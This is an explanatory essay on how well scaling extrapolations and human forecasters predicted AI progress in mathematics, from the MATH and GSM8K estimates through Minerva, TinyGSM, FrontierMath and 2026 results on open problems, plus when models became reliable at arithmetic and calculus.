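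The figure of 100 billion applies to prompting a general model, and smaller models can still benefit from written steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that their fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% on GSM8K with steps and 5.2% without. Training on worked solutions probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, since the GPT-2 models had trained on worked solutions too. They were smaller, had no calculator, and faced much harder problems.

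For the 10^35 estimate, this meant that the most useful technique of the following year looked harmful in the very models that supplied the data. Hendrycks and colleagues did expect written solutions to help once models made fewer mistakes. But their line used scores from models that answered directly, and no point on it could show when that change would come. (Developers later went further and used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at much greater length.)

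### Minerva

Google's Minerva overturned the estimate. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made it by further training three sizes of PaLM on 17.5 billion tokens of web pages containing mathematics, 21 billion tokens of scientific papers and a little general text. They processed the web pages so that the formulas stayed intact. Minerva had no calculator. Its prompt for MATH contained four problems with worked solutions, so it wrote out its steps before answering.

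For the highest scores they added majority voting, which Wang and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier as self-consistency. The model solves the same problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the system submits the most common final answer, so no verifier has to be trained to choose among the answers.

Voting can work even when most of the solutions are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose mistakes are scattered over many answers. Out of 64 solutions, about 19 will agree on the correct answer. If no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time, none should get more than about six votes. But if 35% of the solutions give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win, and taking more samples makes this more certain. This is why voting soon stops helping.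 Minerva reached 97% of its eventual voting accuracy with 64 solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on GSM8K.

The scores of PaLM and Minerva make it possible to separate some of the causes:

| Test and size | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| MATH, 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| MATH, 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
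| GSM8K, 8 billion | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| GSM8K, 62 billion | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, 540 billion | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

Training on technical text made the biggest difference on MATH, adding 25 points to the largest model's score. Voting among several solutions added another 17. Increasing the size from 62 to 540 billion parameters added only six or seven. The smallest Minerva, with one solution per problem, scored higher than a PaLM model more than 60 times its size.

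The gap between the largest and middle Minerva models might have been wider with equal training, because the largest trained on only 26 billion tokens of the technical mixture and the middle one on 109 billion. Size also made more difference between the smallest and middle models, where going from 8 to 62 billion parameters added 13.5 points.

The ranking is different on GSM8K, where technical text added barely two points to the largest model and voting added 20. Voting had already raised the original PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% in experiments by Wang and colleagues. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary text had taught PaLM most of what it needed for grade-school word problems, but little about competition algebra.

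The table doesn't show the separate effect of chain of thought, because PaLM and Minerva both wrote out their working. The gains also can't be added up as if they were independent, because voting relies on the model taking different routes to an answer.

The same log-linear calculation, applied to the MATH scores of the smallest and largest PaLM models, gives about 3 × 10^19 parameters for 40%. Applied to Minerva's scores with a single solution, it gives about 2 × 10^12. The PaLM and Minerva models have the same design and sizes, and the prompts are alike, so additional training on technical text lowered the estimate by seven orders of magnitude. With voting, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model had already passed 40%, so no extrapolation was needed.

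Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva had memorised the test. They searched the mathematical web pages for the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved with the strongest majorities, and found none of them. When they reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers, accuracy did not clearly fall. The model's method also sometimes differed from the official one. For a particle at (3 sin(t/4), 3 cos(t/4)), the official solution finds the speed by dividing the circle's circumference by the time for one circuit. Minerva differentiated the position, took the length of the resulting vector, and got the same answer, 3/4.

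The scores slightly overstate Minerva's ability, because only the final answer counted. Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of solutions from the 62-billion-parameter model and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and 30% at the hardest level. They also used algebra software to recognise equivalent answers, which raised the score by about one point. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a gap of more than 20 orders of magnitude.

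### TinyGSM

Minerva was still a very large model. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) asked how small a model could be and still reach 80% on GSM8K. They started with Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, and used three ingredients.

The first was synthetic data. The team showed GPT-3.5 questions from GSM8K's training set and asked it to write similar ones with solutions. This produced 12.3 million problems for about $3,600. Roughly a third included irrelevant details, to teach the model to ignore them. The team discarded problems without numbers and solutions that would not run, but did not check whether the solutions were right.

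The second was code, with each solution written as a short Python program. For a party with 10 trays of food at $50 each and 8 cases of drinks at $20 each, the program stores the four numbers, multiplies each quantity by its price, and adds the results. The model has to choose the right operations, but the computer running the program does the calculations, which prevents arithmetic mistakes. However, Liu and colleagues found that code did worse than ordinary language on problems that require solving an equation.

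The third was a verifier, similar to Cobbe and colleagues', that chose among 48 candidate programs. GSM8K's own training problems served only to train this verifier and to supply the example questions for GPT-3.5.

Fine-tuning on the synthetic problems raised Phi-1.5's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier of the same size raised it to 81.5%. (A shorter workshop version of *TinyGSM* gives 80.1%.) That is slightly higher than the 77.4% scored by GPT-3.5, which generated the training problems. A generator with 125 million parameters reached 63.1% alone and 76.1% with the larger verifier. Majority voting helped little because the small models often repeated the same wrong answer.

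The generator and verifier together are nearly four million times smaller than the model in the 10^16 estimate, but this comparison leaves out the teacher model, GPT-3.5, which had to exist before anyone could generate the training data cheaply. *TinyGSM* therefore shows how small a model can be once a larger one has learned the skill, not how large the first model to learn it must be. The training problems were also close variants of those in GSM8K, so the 81.5% score is weak evidence of ability in other kinds of mathematics. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems with misleading variations, the system scored 75.6%.

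GPT-3.5 may have seen the test questions and reproduced them in the synthetic data. Liu and colleagues found that only 22 of the 11 million synthetic questions shared a run of 13 words with a test question, but this check misses paraphrases.

MetaMath, a model that Liu and colleagues include in their results, allows a closer comparison with the original estimate. It is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and it scored 82.3% with one written solution per problem, without code or a verifier. Llama 2 was a stronger starting point than GPT-3. It scored 56.8% before this fine-tuning, while the largest GPT-3 scored 35% after fine-tuning. MetaMath also had more training problems than Cobbe and colleagues used, because its developers rewrote and extended existing ones. The better base model and the extra data were enough to beat the estimate by five orders of magnitude.

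Cobbe and colleagues also estimated that the 175-billion-parameter model would probably need at least 100 times more training data to reach 80%. This second estimate has held up better. TinyGSM has about 1,600 times as many problems as the original training set. They were right that data was important, though the model trained on TinyGSM was more than 100 times smaller than the one they had in mind.

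### "If trends continue"

Both papers made their estimates conditional and used them to argue for new methods. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that, if trends continued, enlarging Transformers, the network design behind all these models, would not be enough to solve MATH any time soon. Cobbe and colleagues said that the resources that scaling would require strongly motivated a search for methods that scale better, and then presented one. On this reading, Minerva and TinyGSM don't refute the estimates, because they broke the trend by using new methods, as both papers had recommended.

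Good evidence supports this defence. Extending the GPT-2 line to 540 billion parameters gives 10.2% on MATH. PaLM, at that size and before its technical training, scored 8.8%. The two set-ups differ, since PaLM saw only a few examples and wrote out its steps, but the line was roughly right over this range, if slightly too high. Making general-purpose models larger was a slow way to improve on MATH.

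This defence works better for Cobbe and colleagues, whose estimate was fairly stable and who had measured how far a different method could shift it. The MATH estimate would have been unreliable even if methods had stayed the same, because the GPT-2 scores could not distinguish a requirement of 10^28 parameters from one of 10^49. The scores supported the claim that performance improved slowly with model size, but not a specific rate.

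Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that strong results would require conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs. Whether Minerva contained any is debatable. It used the same network design and next-token training as PaLM, but it trained on more mathematical text, was prompted with worked solutions, and chose the most common of many sampled answers. These were real improvements, but they were simple to apply and arrived within 15 months of the paper. Anyone who took the paper to mean that models would do poorly on MATH for many years had to assume that such improvements would come slowly. Forecasters who had published predictions for MATH were also surprised.

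The paper contained a hint that the trend could shift. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters trained on AMPS did about as well on MATH as a GPT-3 with 13 billion that was not, so training on one dataset helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in size. But other small-scale tests were misleading. When Hendrycks and colleagues added three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics website to the training of a 0.3-billion-parameter model, its score fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. Yet Minerva's largest gain on MATH came from training much larger models on nearly 120 gigabytes of mathematical web pages and papers. A forecaster who tested ideas on GPT-2 in 2021 would have had reason to reject both written steps and mathematical text from the web.

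## How well did human forecasters predict progress in mathematics?

Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated how large a model would need to be to score 40% on MATH, but not when anyone would reach that score. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose research group had built the dataset, commissioned a forecasting contest in August 2021, five months after MATH came out. Contestants on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, estimated the best score anyone would have reported on MATH by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They did the same for MMLU and for two tests of image and video recognition, with a $5,000 prize pool for each of the four benchmarks. They had to assign probabilities to the possible scores, so Steinhardt could later check how confident they had been as well as how accurate.

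When the forecasts were made, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The contestants' combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Minerva scored 50.3%. They had given almost no probability to a score that high. They also badly underestimated progress on MMLU, where they forecast 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, but recognition of deliberately altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

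The contestants can't have relied much on the scaling trend for MATH. They forecast that the best score would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% within a year. On the line through the GPT-2 scores, that would take more than four orders of magnitude more parameters, and nobody was going to build a model that large in that time. Their forecast of 52% for June 2025 would take 35 orders of magnitude more parameters. They must have expected better methods, or much larger gains from scale than the line implied. Steinhardt found the 52% surprisingly high because most people would score below half. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was far too hard for models.

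Hypermind's software limited how widely contestants could spread their probability, but that doesn't explain why their forecasts were too low. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

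The miss looked larger because Google released Minerva's result on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score on record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. The contestants' more serious mistake was being so confident about a new test that few people had yet tried to beat. One reader of Steinhardt's review suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

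### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt spent an hour with the research group forecasting the next year's MATH score using several approaches, and published the reasoning.

They began with the improvements still available to Minerva. Its 62-billion-parameter model produced at least one correct, properly reasoned solution among 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but majority voting chose the right answer on only 43%, so a better way of choosing could add up to 25 points. Steinhardt estimated the benefit of training the base model on more text with a rough scaling argument. Chinchilla performed about as well as a PaLM-style model four times its size, and making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added seven points, so training on more text should add about four points.

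| Possible improvement | Gain expected in July 2022 | Steinhardt's view a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among solutions better than by majority vote | 8 points, at most 25 | about 10, but ineligible under the contest rules |
| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1, because the new model had less |
| Better written reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4 | 4 |
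| Larger model | about 2 | 5, plus 2 for more general training text |

Steinhardt did not expect all of these to happen. He estimated that if a large company tried to improve on Minerva, the median gain would be 21 points, to 71%, with a one-in-four chance of a gain of less than 14 points.

The second approach was to extend the trend over time. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since MATH came out, and another year at that rate would give 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the old rate, which again gave 71%. The 60% was a guess, so the agreement between the two approaches is less impressive than it looks. At 40% the answer would have been 64%, and at 80% it would have been 78%.

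Steinhardt then estimated the chance that a year would pass with no progress on MATH. Leading general language models had been appearing at about 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18%. For major papers on mathematics specifically, Steinhardt guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of a year without one. The chance of a year with neither would be 6% if the two were independent. Steinhardt raised it to 12% because they probably weren't, and because a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

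Steinhardt weighed these considerations intuitively to reach a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 74%. The final forecast gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

The result was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics. Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. A forecast of no change would have been 19 points off, and one that extended the monthly trend without a slowdown would have been more than 15 points off.

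The forecast's total was more accurate than the reasoning behind it. Steinhardt later estimated that a larger base model with better and longer training accounted for 11 points, while the forecast had allowed only about six for scale. The difference made up for an expected gain from better selection that did not occur. These figures are guesses, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data. Steinhardt attributed the eight points for written reasoning to fine-tuning the model on those of its own solutions to training problems that reached the right answer. OpenAI had meant this step only to tidy the format.

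The outcome also depended on the rules. OpenAI's better method of choosing solutions would have raised the score to about 80%, but it used training data that the contest did not allow. Weeks after the deadline, another team reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code, and readers disagreed about whether a score achieved with code should count.

### Metaculus, Hypermind and the tournament

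Hypermind's contestants gave a median forecast of about 64% for June 2023. This was too low, but nearly as close as Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts. Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done best on MATH, because its distribution was narrower and still included the result. On MMLU, however, Hypermind predicted 72.5% and the result was 86.4%, again far outside its distribution. Overall, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first by a small margin.

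The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is harder to compare because its participants forecast MATH scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Its 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in earlier contests. They made forecasts, debated them and then forecast again. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024, which Minerva had almost reached already. Their later forecasts were much higher. One participant cited Hypermind's low forecast as a reason not to underestimate progress again. The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%.

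That was still too cautious. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its own tournament, superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the MATH score that models achieved, and experts 21.4%. But over the 38 tournament questions settled so far, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions suited such a rule because they involved slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. The rule also extends a quantity over time, whereas a scaling law is used to predict a score from compute.

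In July 2022, Metaculus users had just seen Minerva but still expected slower progress than occurred. Their median forecasts were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. Another Metaculus forecast was much more accurate. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the best result by 2025, and the community figure was 95%, compared with an actual result of 94.8%. However, the 95% appears to date from when the question closed on 1 January 2025, by which time forecasters could look up the latest scores, so the 2022 medians are a better test.

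### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The tournament's participants also forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had put the probability of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, their worst result among the four AI benchmarks in its review.

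MATH scores were of limited use to forecasters predicting an Olympiad gold medal. The best human contestants need about a minute for a typical MATH problem and well over an hour for an Olympiad problem, which requires a proof instead of a short answer. OpenAI's system worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. Forecasters in 2022 had no series of Olympiad scores to extrapolate, so they had to judge whether progress on short problems would carry over to long ones. After Minerva, one mathematician was surprised that Metaculus's expected date for the gold medal had barely moved.

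Superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the results on MATH (9.3%), MMLU (7.2%) and QuALITY (20.1%), a test of reading long passages. A good forecaster can miss a single unlikely event, but all four forecasts missed in the same direction. The four outcomes aren't independent, however, since better language models drove them all.

### FrontierMath at the end of 2025

The most accurate forecast was for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The website AI Digest ran a survey on AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI later reviewed. Most of the 421 participants had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%.

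Part of that accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The overall median therefore depended on how many people answered at each time, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after.

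The participants were reasonably realistic about their uncertainty. Of the 132 valid 80% intervals they gave for FrontierMath, 76.5% contained the result. But the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while the final score came from Epoch AI's, which often produced lower scores. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was about 19%.

Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a higher score. In May 2025 the reviewer thought the best model would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle graduate mathematics should have solved about three-quarters. But those levels didn't reliably predict which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The reviewer also thought o3's sudden jump had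 carried too much weight. The reasoning was based mainly on recent scores and a judgement about how hard the remaining problems were, and none of it began with a scaling law.

### Predicting a model that already exists

Forecasters who answered questions about FrontierMath before o3 misjudged what existing models could do as well as future progress, since OpenAI was about to announce a model far ahead of the public record. People can be just as uncertain about a model they can use. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which the player reads questions, including one that requires integration by parts, and enters the probability that GPT-4 answered each correctly. Carlini made it because many people spoke confidently about the limits of language models without seeming to know what current ones could do.

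GPT-4 was already finished, so a player doesn't have to guess its size, its release date or what new methods its developers will find. Predicting whether it solved a particular problem is still hard. To integrate x·eˣ by parts, a model has to split the product, apply the rule and subtract eˣ from x·eˣ. It could drop the minus sign even if its training data included hundreds of similar integrals. Luck on single problems mostly cancels out in an average over thousands, so a player who knew GPT-4's exact average on calculus problems would still not know whether it got this one right.

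### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Every AI system had failed the hardest problem at the 2025 Olympiad, and Cotra gave about an 80% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in 2026. In July several systems achieved perfect scores. Cotra gave only about a 20% chance that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Some readers doubted the agents could explain the results well enough for a journal, so Planned Obsolescence (2026) called the outcome ambiguous, but judged that progress had exceeded the forecast in spirit and that mathematics overall was well ahead of the January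 forecasts.

Cotra's January forecast for FrontierMath, which runs to the end of December, relied much more on a trend. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra added about a year's growth to the top score of 154 to get 169, which corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath's three original levels. She then lowered the forecast to about 80% because progress usually slows near the maximum score.

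Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a market on a fourth and harder level of the benchmark. In February 2026, its traders gave a 13% chance that the best score would reach 80% by the end of the year. In September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before. This suggests that the traders underestimated AI progress, but it does not settle the market, because different models solved different problems and the market counts a single system's score.

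Forecasts about famous open problems were further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2040. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, which is about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

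Metaculus users expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in about 2035, down from an estimate in the 2040s as recently as July 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so the community's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

The experts' 2030 forecast may have been low partly because of how the question defined "solved". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, noticed that the Clay institute accepts a solution only after it has been published, mathematicians have generally accepted it and at least two years have passed. He therefore gave a 2% probability for 2027, which will probably prove right even though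 AI has already done the mathematics. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the panel's median. A remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems influenced him most. He was unsure whether benchmark scores were relevant at all.

### Did forecasters get better?

Forecasts of MATH scores became much more accurate after 2022, but the scores were also approaching 100%, so forecasts could not miss by as much. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds are about seven for a score of 88% and about 18 for 94.8%. The scores differ by only about seven points, but a model that scores 94.8% makes fewer than half as many mistakes as one that scores 88%.

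| Forecast | Median | Result | Error in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021, for MATH in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7 times too low |
| Hypermind, 2021, for MATH in June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 17 times too low |
| Steinhardt, 2022, for MATH in June 2023 | 73% | 69.6% | 1.2 times too high |
| Metaculus, 2022, for MATH in June 2025 | 88% | at least 94.8% | at least 2.5 times too low |
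| AI Digest survey, for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |

The 2025 results for MATH use the score recorded on Barnett's question that January, whose rules may have differed slightly.

On this measure the forecasts for June 2023 were still far better than those for June 2022, so the ceiling doesn't explain the whole improvement. Much of the rest probably came from better information. By July 2022 forecasters knew that written reasoning, training on technical text and voting worked on MATH, and could estimate how much more each might raise scores. The contestants of 2021 had to allow for a combination of methods that nobody had yet tried on the test. The experts in the later forecasts also made considered, numerical predictions, whereas in 2022 Steinhardt had based his low opinion of experts on casual conversations.

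FrontierMath is the best evidence of real improvement because its scores were far below the ceiling, although the median forecast was helped by errors in opposite directions before and after o3. But that forecast looked only about a year ahead. The Metaculus community made its forecasts for June 2023 and June 2025 in the same month. The first was good, but the second had an error in the odds at least twice as large.

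## When did models become reliable at arithmetic, trigonometry and calculus?

By the 95% standard, GPT-4 could reliably add and subtract whole numbers of up to 12 digits in March 2023, but not multiply two three-digit numbers. Unaided models reached 95% on long multiplication and standard calculus problems in 2025. They were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Some weaker models do much better when they can run code. Most of these dates come from small or imperfect tests.

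### Arithmetic

*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 two days after its release. The test, MATH 401, consists of 16 groups of 25 calculations plus Euler's equation, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0. GPT-4 scored 84% overall. It got 99% of the additions and subtractions right, including 24 of the 25 with numbers up to a trillion, but none of the 25 products of numbers up to 100,000. ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model, had already got every two-digit product right, so the researchers did not repeat those questions with GPT-4.

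The wrong answers suggest that ChatGPT was not using a calculator. For 71,786 × 21,638 it gave 1,551,402,068, but the correct product is 1,553,305,468. The first three and last two digits are right, but most of the digits between them are wrong. GPT-4 made similar mistakes.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and that its accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers grew. Teaching it a method helped a little. The blog post *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (August 2023) described showing GPT-4 how to split numbers into hundreds, tens and ones. GPT-4 then multiplied 423 by 567 correctly, but with two four-digit numbers it made a mistake adding the 16 partial products.

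By 2025 the result depended mainly on how much a model wrote before answering:

| Tested | Model and conditions | Numbers multiplied | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | up to 100,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, no worked examples | three digits by three digits | 59% |
| 2025 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning (about 21 tokens) | up to 15 significant digits | 14.2% |
| 2025 | GPT-5, maximum reasoning (about 8,700 tokens) | up to 15 significant digits | 97.8% |
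| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, five attempts at each of seven products | two to nine digits | 35 out of 35 |

The GPT-5 scores come from *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave each model 500 problems of each type and told it not to use tools. Even at its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5 got only 91.4% of divisions right, and 34.4% of standard deviations of two to five numbers. The researchers could not see whether OpenAI's servers ran a calculator anyway, so they treat these scores as upper limits. Hidden calculator use is less of a concern with OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, a model of about 120 billion parameters that anyone can download and run. It got 87.2% of multiplications right.

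The 2026 scores come from *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test that was later updated. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 also got everything right. In the first run, in May 2025, no model was marked correct on the hardest product, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, but JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit result in the answer key, so a correct answer would have counted as a mistake. By June 2026 the same seven products had been online for a year, and five attempts at one problem are weak evidence about other problems of the same length.

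Addition became reliable earlier, but only for numbers up to a certain length. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the numbers grew longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, but it still made some errors because it either did not use code or copied the result wrongly.

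In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 found the largest or smallest number in a short list 98.8% of the time with minimal reasoning and every time with maximum reasoning. Ni (2026) argues in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that leading models still often fail at elementary tasks, for example by judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Given the test results, that claim is too strong for comparisons, but it holds up better for long calculations done without much working.

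### Trigonometry

There is less evidence on trigonometry. On the Precalculus part of MATH, which includes trigonometry, the largest GPT-2 scored 8.8% in 2021. In April 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported 29.8% for GPT-4 in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a method that gives the model its earlier answers as hints. That August, a system that let GPT-4 run code scored 67.8% on Precalculus, compared with 84.3% on MATH overall.

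Developers usually publish only the average over all seven subjects. By January 2025 the best average was 94.8%, but Precalculus makes up only 11% of the test problems, so a model could get that score while getting nearly half of Precalculus wrong. Probably no model's errors were that concentrated in one subject, but the average alone doesn't show when models became reliable at trigonometry.

Calculating a sine or cosine is a different skill from solving a trigonometry problem. GPT-4 got 68% of these calculations right in MATH 401, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 8% for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Answers had to be correct to about three decimal places, so some of the errors were probably arithmetic.

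### Calculus

OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on AP Calculus BC, an American school exam that covers roughly a year of university calculus. That score placed it between the 43rd and 59th percentiles of test takers, so it was about as good as a typical candidate, who makes many mistakes. GPT-3.5 had scored 1, the lowest mark.

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) tests university calculus more precisely. It starts with 100 problems that have no story to interpret: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions. It then adds more than 35,000 variants, made by changing the numbers, replacing numbers with letters, or writing simple expressions in complicated ways. Some models tried the problems twice, once told to use Python and once told not to use code.

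| Model | Original problems, no code | Original problems, with code | Whole set, no code | Whole set, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 76% | 16.8% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 83% | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 87% | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 92% | 78.1% | 76.1% |

Code nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on the original problems but did not help the two reasoning models at the bottom of the table. A test that allowed code would therefore have dated competent calculus about one generation of OpenAI's models earlier than a test that did not. With 100 problems, the standard error of a score of 95% is about two points, so these models were at the threshold of reliability but not clearly past it.

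The variants show how narrow that reliability was. One change turns the integral of x²eˣ into the integral of x²e^(Fx), where F is an unspecified constant. The method is still integration by parts, with one extra substitution. On variants with unspecified constants, o4-mini's unaided accuracy fell from 95% to 71.8%. The whole set is a harsher test than most exams, because over half of its problems contain disguised forms of the number 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax), which few exams would include. SymPy, a standard algebra program, solved only 39.2% of the whole set.

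Other tests from 2025 and 2026 place the leading models at or a little below 95%:

- *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) tested 24 models on that year's new university entrance exam. GPT-5 got full marks when it read the questions as English text. Averaged over all the models and formats, calculus was the weakest area, at 75.3%.
- *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (2025) tested Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download, on real university exams. It scored 80% on the final exam of the second calculus course, above the class average, and did slightly worse in the third course, which covers functions of several variables.
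- *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used multiple-choice questions at university level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9% and GPT-5 90.6%. Vector calculus was the hardest area for most models, which often got a sign wrong or misapplied the chain rule.

### Right answers and right arguments

Most of these tests check only the final answer, so they don't measure whether a model can write out a correct derivation. Minerva, for example, sometimes reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

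In June 2025, Ernest Davis, who had criticised Lample and Charton's integration network, read models' full answers to twenty problems he had written. He meant the problems to be unusual but not very hard, and guessed that a capable mathematics student with suitable software would score 80–90% (Davis, 2025, *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*). OpenAI's o3 scored 68–78%, depending on partial credit, and o4-mini-high scored 65%. With web search turned on, o4-mini-high scored about 83%, although the searches had no obvious use on most of the problems where its score improved. OpenAI had published almost nothing about what that setting did.

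All three versions correctly answered the integral-calculus question and one on basic trigonometry. They also proved a geometry result that had taken Davis three hours, using a theorem he had not known. But none of them gave a complete proof of one claim in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. The proof had an obvious part and a second part that was easy to overlook. Without web search, o4-mini-high stated the second part correctly but supported it with plainly false statements, which a grader who checked only the conclusion would have missed. o3 later proved the part it had left out when asked, so its first proof was incomplete partly because it did not identify everything a full proof needed.

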